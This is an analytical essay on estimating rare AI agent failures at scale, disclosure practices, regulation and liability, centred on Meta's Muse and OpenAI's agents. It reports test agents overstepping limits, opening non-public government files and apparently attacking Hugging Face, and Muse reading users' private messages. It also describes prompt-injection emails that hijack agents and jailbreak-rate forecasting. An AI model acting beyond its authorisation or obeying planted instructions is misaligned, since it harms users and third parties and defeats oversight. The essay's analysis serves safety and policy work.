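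Replaying real conversations on a new model can reveal unexpected dangers, but only fairly common ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't detect problems that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. If each task in the example is one message, a fault slightly rarer than that would occur up to 2,500 times a day without appearing in the forecast.

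For faults common enough to measure, OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for planning. Occasional large errors matter more at this scale. At 500 million replies a day, an error as large as Williams and colleagues' on the calculator trick would mean that a developer who had prepared for 8,500 cases faced 176,000.

### Forecasting from the worst results

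A tester who runs each prompt once learns only whether it caused a failure that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. Two planted emails might both do nothing on the first try, but one might hijack the agent once in 50 tries and the other once in 2,000.

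The most dangerous email among millions will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that this danger tends to grow predictably with the number of prompts, so a developer can extrapolate beyond the test.

1. The tester runs 1,000 planted emails many times each. The most dangerous one succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and the tenth most dangerous 0.05 per cent.
2. The top email represents the worst 1 in 1,000, and the tenth represents the worst 1 in 100.
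3. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are about −3.9 and −7.6. Looking ten times further into the tail has roughly halved the size of the logarithm.
4. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 emails will have a logarithm of about −2.0, which is a success rate of 13 per cent. The worst of 100,000 will have about −1.04, or 35 per cent.

No email in this test worked more than one time in 50, but the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 will work about a third of the time. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest results, so it depends less on any single one. The expected shape of the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

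Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened about a third of the time with their method, and 72 per cent of the time with a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results.

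A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent for the worst prompt counts as accurate even if the true figure is 10 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful instructions, and those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in real use and that attackers don't adapt. A fraudster who rewrites each failed email breaks both assumptions, so the forecasts are a better guide to accidents than to attacks. The experiments used chat requests and multiple-choice questions, not agents with mailboxes, and covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 tests to 500 million tasks is a 500,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue that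 far, but checking it would require the kind of huge test that the method is meant to replace.

Newer methods can estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building an unsafe version of the model that often produces harmful outputs, then correcting for how much less likely the original model is to produce them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful outputs about 95 per cent of the time.

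In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare failure occurs by working in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour and search similar prompts for worse. They then multiply the fractions kept at each stage, so six stages that each keep one prompt in ten give a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 runs to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4, produced absurdly long answers.

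But the prompts came from an artificial mix, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their results as rates in actual use. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of an agent, but not to supply the failure rate for the formula. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that an overestimate can also do harm by sending a safety team after the wrong problem.

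### Failures that arrive together

The 500 failures a day in the example are an average. If the failures are independent, there will be between 455 and 545 of them on nearly every day, and a bank can hire enough staff to handle that. The same yearly total could also come from a bad update that causes 182,500 wrong payments in one day, with no failures on the other 364. Tests of the old version could not rule that out, however many it passed.

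Products with many users have many shared parts that can leak one user's data to another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran each account's code in a separate container, but all the containers could reach the same internal service, so code in one container could leave data there for code in another to read. In a demonstration, the researchers used this to move email from one account's connected Gmail to another account's session.

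An attacker had to get each victim to open a prepared prompt or a shared conversation, so the flaw did not expose every mailbox at once. But the flaw was in infrastructure that served many customers, so careful settings in one account would not have removed it. The shared infrastructure also made the repair quick, because OpenAI closed the route with a central change and no user had to install anything.

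Failures can also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues on how decision systems built from the same trained components can repeatedly exclude the same individuals. Something similar could happen with bills. If a model misreads handwritten account numbers, customers of a plumber who writes invoices by hand will have payments go wrong repeatedly, while most users will have no errors. A 1 in 550 chance per year would then be correct as an average, but too high for most users and far too low for that plumber's customers.

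### Many products, few models

Switching to another company's agent may not help if it runs on the same model. Staufer and colleagues warn that almost all indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which creates possible single points of failure. A price rise, an outage or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. They also see a benefit in that evaluators can concentrate on a few models. Nine of the thirty products let customers choose between model providers, which would help a business that needs to leave one quickly.

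Models from different companies can also share weaknesses. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average number of attacks needed fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after all eight were trained on outputs from the model DeepSeek-R1.

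In a group of ten small models, the weaknesses they shared grew faster than those of the individual models. A developer that tested only its own model could miss most of this change. The experiments used openly available models and attackers with full access to them, so they do not show how much the leading commercial agents share weaknesses.

Shared weaknesses also make it less useful to have one model check another. Suppose an agent's model misses one planted instruction in 100, and so does a second model that checks its work. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If the second model misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss one in 200, which is fifty times as many. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more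 often than chance would explain, so counting providers can overstate how much variety a system has.

It is debatable how much more often models agree than they would by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the analyst expects of independent models and on which models and questions are compared. Under some choices, the excess agreement almost disappears. For example, two models may both fail a question simply because it is very hard. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for similarity. But the damage from a fraudulent email doesn't depend on why two agents both fall for it, so anyone estimating that damage needs the total overlap between their failures, not just the excess over chance.

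### What a large audience is worth to an attacker

The formula treats the failure rate as fixed, but for attacks it can rise with the number of users. In an invented example, a fraudster spends $20,000 developing an email that hijacks a certain agent. The email works on one user in 10,000, brings in $200 each time it works, and costs almost nothing to send.

With one million users, the fraudster robs 100 people and takes $20,000, which only covers the cost. With 100 million users, the same email robs 10,000 people and takes $2 million. Nobody would attack the small product for profit, so its users may be safe even with a weak agent. Their risk rises as the product grows, even if the agent gets no worse.

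This depends on attackers being able to reuse an attack, and the public competitions suggest that they often can. Most of the successful attacks in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* were tailored to one model and one task, but a significant minority worked on several models and tasks with only small changes. Attacks that beat the strongest models transfer best to other models, and Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A fraudster with the resources to beat the best-defended agent may therefore be able to use the same attack on several of its competitors.

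A mass attack is also easier to discover. An email sent to 100 million people will soon reach a security researcher, and a central filter can then block it for everyone. A careful thief might instead target a few hundred rich people and keep the method secret for longer.

Evidence of attacks on the real web is still modest. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans found 32 per cent more malicious planted instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests organised tools more than isolated experiments. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers thought attackers had not yet used the published research on a large scale. The researchers expected attacks to become more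 frequent and more complex.

These scans ended more than six months before Meta released Muse, so they don't show what attackers did once a free AI agent with a mass audience was available. They also don't establish that the number of users caused the 32 per cent rise over three months.

### What growth leaves unchanged

For ordinary mistakes, the risk to each user does not depend on how many other people use the agent. A user with a 1 in 550 chance of a wrong payment this year had the same chance when the product had a thousand users. If it is reasonable for that user to accept the risk to save time, the fact that 100 million others face the same risk is no reason to stop them.

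Benefits also grow in proportion to use. If each task saves one minute, 500 million tasks save more than eight million hours a day. The agent may also replace a less reliable process. Suppose every task in the example is a payment, and people who pay bills by hand enter a wrong account number once in 100,000 payments. They would make 5,000 mistakes a day, compared with the agent's 500. Reporting only the agent's 500 mistakes would leave out the net reduction of 4,500.

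This defence works for people who chose the agent and knew roughly how often it fails. It is weaker for users who don't know the failure rate, and weaker still for people who get none of the benefit, such as the sister whose Signal messages Muse read. As the number of users grows, agents can also read messages from more people who don't use them. If each of 100 million users exchanges private messages with 20 people, and even a small share of those people are non-users, then a very large group is exposed to a risk they never considered.

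### Starting with one per cent

A large user base helps safety in one way, by exposing rare faults sooner. With 500 wrong payments a day, a developer that hears about one in twenty will get its first complaint after about an hour. If it had released the agent to 1 per cent of the users, the same fault would cause only five wrong payments a day, but the first complaint would take about four days.

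| Users | Failures a day | Average wait for a first complaint | Failures during a three-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 4 days | 15 |
| 10 million | 50 | 10 hours | 150 |
| 100 million | 500 | 1 hour | 1,500 |

However many users there are, the fault harms about twenty people before the first complaint, because it takes about twenty failures to produce one. With a smaller release, it harms fewer people while the developer finds the cause and fixes it. In total, about 35 people are affected with one million users, compared with about 1,520 with 100 million. The smaller release delays discovery of the fault by four days, which seems worth accepting.

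A small release reduces harm more when a fault affects every user at once. If a bad update exposes every connected mailbox, it affects at most a million people in the small release. That limit helps even though the fault would be equally obvious in a larger release.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the fault. If the agent is sending bank statements to a thief and no user can tell, a month at 1 per cent produces 150 thefts and no complaints, so the release is expanded. The first stage can also miss very rare faults. One that occurs once in 100 million tasks would appear on average once every 20 days among a million users, and five times a day after the full release. Some attackers may also wait for the full release, when the same email would earn them more. A first stage without complaints is therefore good evidence that the agent is not making common, visible mistakes, but it does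 little to rule out theft.

### Small losses and a single catastrophe

Adding up failures makes sense when each one is small and someone can correct it. If each of the 500 wrong payments is a $240 plumber's bill, the daily loss is $120,000, or about 44 cents per user per year. A developer charging $20 a month could refund every victim with little effect on its revenue. Requiring it to do so would also give it a reason to reduce the failure rate.

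A refund fund cannot make up for an agent helping somebody carry out a serious attack, because most of the victims are not customers and even one case may be too many. If an agent performed 500 million tasks a day and gave such help once in 100 billion tasks, there would be an 84 per cent chance of at least one case within a year. No test of any practical size would have revealed the risk.

The formula is also a poor model of this danger because dangerous requests aren't a random sample of tasks. The risk depends on how many people want to do serious harm, how often they try, and how often the safeguards fail, so a hundred million people using agents to pay bills add nothing to it. If 1,000 people who want to do serious harm make 20 attempts each, and the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail about 20 times. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed by trying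 repeatedly even when no single prompt works reliably.

A wide release makes it easier for the few people who could use a model's answer in an attack to get access, and the developer can't tell them from other customers by the price they pay. Most people who got such an answer would lack the skill or materials to use it, and the answer may be wrong.

Good average behaviour is little reassurance when an agent has many users. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that developers usually train models to do well on average, which may fail to control the chance of a very rare and very harmful output. Searching for inputs that trigger such an output can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

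For severe harm, a model's abilities are a better basis for a release decision than its observed failure rate. If expert testers can't get useful help with an attack even after removing the safeguards, adding users adds little to the risk. If they can, the developer has to rely on safeguards that work against persistent people, and may have to restrict the ability to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Releasing the model to only 1 per cent of the public would offer little protection, since anyone planning an attack could try to join that group.

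### When only the developer knows

A fault does more damage if the people who could protect themselves don't know about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes a ChatGPT flaw that put data from connected services such as Gmail, Outlook and GitHub at risk. A researcher at the security company Radware reported it to OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware made it public on 8 January 2026.

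For about three months, users who would have disconnected their mailboxes if they had known about the risk had no reason to do so. If ten million people had a mailbox connected (an invented figure), they were exposed for a total of about 900 million person-days without knowing it. For about three weeks after the repair, people whose data had been stolen still had no particular reason to check.

Connected services could also have acted. A mail provider that knows about a fault can limit what the agent's access token allows, or look for unusual requests. A company's security team can turn the connector off for its staff. Other developers can check their own products for the same mistake. This may be urgent, because Check Point has warned, according to TechRadar, that the design behind the ChatGPT container flaw could exist on other platforms.

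Secrecy also hides patterns that are visible only when all the cases are counted together. If the 500 daily wrong payments are spread equally across 1,000 banks, each bank sees one every two days and will probably blame a careless customer. The developer might have records of all 500. A single bank would have to see hundreds of similar cases, or hear from the developer, before it had good reason to suspect the agent.

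Waiting for a repair before publishing the details can be right, because a description of a working attack is most useful to attackers while the attack still works, and a product with 100 million users gives them a lot to steal. But users can protect themselves without knowing the method. A notice asking them to disconnect their mailboxes for a few days reveals much less than a technical report, although it does show attackers where to look. Switching off the mailbox connector for everyone, without explaining why, would protect even the users who never read security notices, but agents would be unable to search anyone's email for a few days.

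## Whether publication makes release safer, and who should require it

Publishing a safety evaluation makes a release safer only if it changes what somebody does. A tester can discover that a planted invoice can hijack an agent whether or not the developer publishes the result. If the developer does publish it, a researcher might check it, a customer might choose another product, or a bank might block the agent until the developer fixes the fault. The developer might also test more carefully, knowing that others will read the results. There is evidence for some of these effects, but much of it comes from reports that outsiders published after a release.

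### What outsiders have done with published results

The best example of outside checking is by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences and broke most of them. They could test these defences because the inventors had published their methods as well as their scores. However, none of the twelve was a finished agent, and researchers cannot repeat a developer's test if the developer publishes only a result such as "99 per cent resistant".

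When two results are published, readers can also use each to correct the other. OpenAI and AISI published opposite findings on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its scope, and someone who had read only OpenAI's would trust Astra too much with security work.

Published results have done much less to help people choose between agents. Few agents have their own card, and OpenAI and Google measure resistance to attacks in ways that a customer can't compare. To make comparison possible, someone would have to set a standard for the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards left on, and get every developer to follow it.

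Warnings to other companies have worked better. Signal announced its screenshot blocks two days after Reuters reported that Muse could read Signal messages. Apple tightened its Mac permissions after a columnist accused Muse of reading his private chats, according to The Straits Times. In both cases the warning came from outside Meta, weeks after the launch. If Meta had published a list in September of everything Muse could read with its default permissions, Signal could have started building its defences then. This assumes Meta knew what Muse could read, and its staff's surprise suggests that at least some of them didn't.

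It is harder to show that publicity makes companies test at all. Google and xAI published model cards after critics complained that they were missing, but Google said it had already tested its model, and an adviser to xAI said xAI had too. The criticism therefore led the companies to publish documents but may not have led to any extra testing.

In autumn 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported that ten large developers of AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made or promised changes under its supervision. Some of the changes were tougher assessments of their safeguards. The ICO can investigate and fine companies, so its powers probably mattered more than the published report.

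### What publication can cost

Attackers can read safety reports too, and more detailed reports help them more. If a developer publishes the exact email that made its agent forward bank statements, a fraudster can send it immediately. If the developer publishes only that such emails worked in 4 per cent of attempts, the fraudster learns that the attack is worth trying but still has to write the email.

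Some published results can help both thieves and customers. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reported that the model resisted only 67 per cent of attacks on data it would first have to fetch. Thieves could learn from this where the model was weakest, but so could customers, who had few other ways to find out.

Secrecy also protects less when simple attacks work. Criminals hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support system for a password reset, and they had little need for a technical report to do that.

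Withholding details until the company has fixed the flaw, as Radware did with ChatGPT, suits a coding error that has a definite fix. No one has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a developer that waited for one before publishing anything might never publish. A reasonable alternative is to publish the failure rates but withhold the working attacks.

Selective reporting is a more serious problem than the help publication might give attackers, because a developer can mislead without publishing anything false. An advertisement for ChatGPT agent could quote the system card's best score, 99.5 per cent, and leave out the score of 67 per cent. When xAI published its results for Grok 4, it left the column for its consumer apps blank.

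A duty to publish could make this worse, because a company that must publish every result has a reason not to run tests it expects to fail. A rule naming the required tests in advance would remove much of that temptation, but it would also encourage developers to train for those tests.

People who don't understand a permission screen won't study a long system card. Muse users gave the agent access to their phone notifications during set-up, and at least one had no idea what she had allowed. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, also worries that users with little technical understanding may not foresee the consequences of their own instructions.

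Most of the benefit of publication doesn't depend on ordinary users reading the reports. A security analyst at a bank can use a report to decide whether to block an agent for a million customers, and a consumer group can condense forty pages into a two-line warning. These readers need more technical detail than the public does, which is a reason not to make every report short and friendly.

Publishing safety evaluations also delays release somewhat, though probably less than the testing itself does. OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT agent on launch day. A small company would find the work harder.

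### Full results for a few, a summary for everyone

One compromise is for the developer to give the full results to a government institute or an auditor, which then publishes a summary. The reviewers would see the attack texts, the logs and the failures of each safeguard, while the public would learn which version they examined, how hard they attacked it, and what happened. For an agent that pays bills, the reviewers might report that outside testers sent 2,000 planted emails to a working account with every safeguard on, and that three of the emails made the agent leak private data. They might add that the developer had since blocked those three but had not yet repeated the test.

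That summary would help a thief very little. Customers could see from it that the agent still leaks sometimes, and another developer's customers could ask for the same figure.

AISI already does something like this for the most capable models. But customers need the summary before release, and AISI published its results on the Zero Energy network two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Customers also have to trust the institute, whose own test agents have acted without authorisation on the live internet. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for accredited auditors deals with part of this, since someone would check the auditors.

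The bigger difficulty is that a developer can decline testing. Before Muse went on sale in Britain on 24 November 2026, the FCA suggested testing it jointly in the regulator's sandbox, a controlled setting for trying new financial products. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta declined, according to a WIRED report quoted in Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Payne said such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about the launch only the month before. Meta's spokesman said the company had "engaged constructively" with the regulators.

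Meta was largely responsible for the shortage of time, because it chose both the launch date and when to tell the FCA, though it could fairly say that a joint test would have delayed the launch.

A purchase made in the same sandbox days before Muse arrived suggests what regulators can learn there. An AI agent bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's, using Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer. A mandate agreed with the bank capped the agent's spending per payment and per month, and the agent never received the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which Media Drum World notes has no such cap built in. The test was tiny and nobody was attacking the agent, but the bank would have enforced the limits even if the agent had misread the bill or obeyed a fraudster.

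Government oversight of new models before release is also voluntary in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to allow it, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*.

### What companies reveal about their own incidents

Incidents during agent testing inside AI companies give some idea of how quickly developers report bad news. These agents were not consumer products, and no customer had given them a task.

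On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent under test opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so the government went 84 days without knowing. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

A legal deadline could make a developer report a problem sooner after noticing it, but it wouldn't help the developer notice the problem sooner. For that, the developer has to record everything its agents do outside the test environment and search those records promptly.

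The July attack on Hugging Face supports the same conclusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Two months later, OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, according to two people briefed on the matter who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026). The report appeared on 25 September, four days before OpenAI launched Dots. This gap in OpenAI's knowledge weakens any assurance that rests on the developer's knowledge of its own systems. It doesn't show that Dots was unsafe, since a test agent with reduced safeguards differs from a product with approval prompts.

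OpenAI did tell the Australian government, and companies that report such incidents look worse than those that stay silent. Treating the company with the most disclosed incidents as the most dangerous will encourage the others to keep quiet. Requiring all companies to report under the same rules would make the counts fairer.

The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about the testing and deployment of agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Including AISI is sensible, because testing by a public body can expose people to the same accidents as testing by a company.

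### What the law requires

The laws written for advanced AI mostly concern the model. Legislators designed them to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they do little to address everyday errors such as an agent paying the wrong person.

| Rule | Testing before release | Publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including with adversarial tests | No duty to publish the results; the EU's AI Office can ask for them | The model; agents mainly when used for listed high-risk purposes |
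| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with a full report to the AI Office | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The model, tested with tools like those it will have in use |
| California's SB 53 | No fixed tests; large developers must follow their own published framework for catastrophic risk | Yes, a report that includes a summary of the risk assessments, no later than release | The model |
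| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | The model |

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. An agent built on such a model is a separate "AI system" under the Act. The Act requires a safety test of the finished agent only if it is used for something on the high-risk list, which includes hiring and credit scoring but not paying household bills.

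Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. It follows the compromise described above, with the full report going to the AI Office and a shorter version to the public. Signatories also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

SB 53 would settle part of the argument over late model cards. Since January 2026, covered developers have had to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind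 of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. At $240 each, the hypothetical agent's 182,500 wrong payments in a year would cost its users about $43.8 million, spread over thousands of unrelated cases. California's developers could therefore leave that risk out of their reports.

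SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours. Both laws define such incidents narrowly, and an agent that opened files without hurting anyone might not qualify. Privacy law is more useful for ordinary leaks. In the EU and the UK, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This rule could have applied to the bank balances that Muse sent to Meta staff if they had belonged to British customers, but not if they were invented.

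Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028 that California's law lacks. That requirement does not by itself oblige developers to test an agent before release or publish the auditor's findings. How much the audits help someone who has connected their mailbox to an agent will depend on whether auditors examine the harness and its permissions as well as the model.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, so it creates no legal duty to test a model or an agent, or to publish anything about either.

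These rules also don't cover many of the companies that sell agents. For HubSpot's business agents, OpenAI has to report on the model. HubSpot decides what the agents can read and which actions need approval, but the frontier laws generally don't require it to publish a test of those choices.

### How regulators responded to Muse

Consumer and privacy law does apply to the finished agent. On 16 November 2026, eight days before Muse arrived in Britain, the UK's digital regulators wrote jointly to ministers. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators expect companies to identify and meet the legal requirements before launching an agent, and to assess later changes against the same requirements.

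A single report on a model may not be enough for an agent, because the developer's legal duties can change with what the agent does and what data it can access. Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that explains a household's spending and later begins to recommend credit cards. The developer may then need authorisation as a credit broker, even if the model is the same. An agent with access to an inbox will also process information about people who wrote to the user and have never used the product. The company has to consider how to inform them and whether it needs a data protection impact assessment.

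UK law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This may be the nearest thing in current law to a pre-release evaluation of an agent, but the company writes the assessment itself and generally doesn't have to publish it.

On launch day, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) said that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and the feedback as Muse develops. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The reference to the wider public matters because it covers people like the sister whose Signal message Muse read.

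The scheme gives the ICO information that no customer can get, and it continues after the launch, when several of Muse's faults appeared. But it is voluntary, and the statement includes no timetable for the reports and no promise to publish them. If Meta's reports show that Sentinel often lets private data out, the public will learn of it only if the ICO or Meta discloses it.

The ICO's general expectations are stricter. Malcolm (2026) wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that companies must be able to demonstrate their compliance on an ongoing basis, and that the ICO will act against those that rush to market without considering privacy. He also acknowledged that agents raise new questions about how the law applies. Guidance is due in spring 2027, so companies launching agents before then must work out some of the answers themselves.

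The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, got Meta to change its terms before the launch. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* quotes the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, who said the changes made the terms fairer. She added that the CMA now had to "examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice", so its examination of the product would come after the launch.

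Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* explains that the CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its annual global turnover if it finds a breach. The CMA's guidance of March 2026 describes testing as crucial when preparing an agent, and holds a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company built the agent. The guidance clearly covers a shop whose own agent refuses a valid refund, but it is less clear what happens when a customer's agent misreads the customer's instructions to the shop.

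In the United States, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November that he was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse. He has sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit. According to MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), the demand covers how Meta uses people's data, the pages Muse can create about everyone in a user's life, and children's use of Muse. Meta has 30 days to respond. Knudsen's office did not name the other states.

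96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) reports that the demand includes records on the profiling of people who don't use Muse. Outsiders could not have obtained these records by asking. They might also help settle whether Muse sent its users real bank balances or invented ones. Knudsen called the allegations "troubling", but opening an investigation doesn't establish that Meta broke the law, and the records may never become public.

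By then Muse had an estimated 14 million downloads. An investigation can lead to compensation and better safeguards for the next product, but it starts after people have connected their accounts. The British regulators did speak to Meta before Muse went on sale, but they had no test of their own to rely on.

### Who pays when Muse makes a mistake

Zuckerberg argues that safety should be left to the companies partly because they face "significant liability" for harm. Muse's American terms hold users responsible for the agent's actions, The Straits Times reported. That is hard to reconcile with his claim about liability.

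El Balad's *بوليتيكو* summarises Politico's comparison of the American and British terms. In the United States, Meta disclaims responsibility, as far as the law allows, for losses from the agent's unintended, mistaken or unauthorised actions. It also limits its liability to $250, except for its own gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

Suppose Muse reads the plumber's $240 bill as $2,400, and the user approves the payment without checking. The user has overpaid by $2,160. If the disclaimer holds, Meta owes nothing. If only the $250 limit applies, the user still loses at least $1,910 unless the plumber or the bank returns the money.

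If 10,000 people suffered that mistake, they would lose $21.6 million in total, and Meta would owe them at most $2.5 million. A $5 million repair would cost far less than the losses it prevented, but liability alone would not give Meta a financial incentive to make it.

Meta might make the repair anyway. It could lose far more than $5 million if customers stopped trusting Muse, and it might refund people to avoid bad publicity. The limit also should not bind a non-user whose private message the agent exposed, because that person never signed the contract that sets it. They would still have to discover the leak, prove the harm and find a law that gives them a claim.

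The British terms have no financial limit. They require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, Media Drum World reported, but also warn that its outputs may be wrong and that it may not complete actions as intended. UK law already includes this duty of care in consumer contracts, so Meta's stating it adds little. No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for an AI agent that spends somebody's money.

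The approval prompt may work against the customer in such a case, because Meta can argue that a user who tapped "yes" on the wrong order is responsible for the mistake. That would be fair if the prompt clearly showed the wrong item, but much less fair if it showed only the shop's name and a total.

Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act makes credit card companies share liability for many purchases costing between £100 and £30,000, but the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether this applies to purchases made through an AI platform.

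Product liability law may eventually help. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed treating software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person could then claim for some kinds of harm without proving that the developer was careless. The EU has already made this change for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Its directive covers the destruction of personal files, which could include photographs deleted by an agent, but not purely financial losses, such as an agent overpaying a bill.

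The difference between the two sets of terms is some of the best evidence on whether incentives are enough. Meta sold much the same agent in both countries. It had not offered Americans unlimited liability even after more than ten million downloads in North America, but a few weeks of talks with the CMA led it to improve its British terms. Zuckerberg is right that liability can encourage a company to be careful, but Meta had excluded most of that liability from its own contract, and a regulator had to ask it to restore some.

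### What shops and banks can demand

Businesses that connect their services to an agent can require evidence of its safety without waiting for a new law. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet are among the companies that have agreed to give Muse easier access to their apps and websites. In their joint letter, the UK regulators ask businesses considering such deals to contact them early.

Legal 500 recommends contracts that state which data the agent can read, which actions it may take and when a person has to approve them. The contract can also require notice, a test or permission before the developer adds a new ability. For example, a shop might let Muse check on a delivery but require test results before letting it request refunds. If something went wrong, either side could suspend only that feature, and shared records would show what the user asked for and what the agent did.

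This could work faster than legislation, because a developer that wants a large supermarket as a partner has a reason to cooperate. A small shop doesn't have that leverage. If a company offers no connector, Muse uses the company's ordinary website, according to The Paypers (2026), so the shop's main choice is whether to block the agent, which might lose it the sale.

A supermarket will also ask about the risks to itself. It may want proof that Muse orders the right groceries and doesn't claim false refunds, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether Muse leaks a customer's bank statements. Its contract might keep the results confidential, and then a customer who has connected a mailbox to Muse would never see them.
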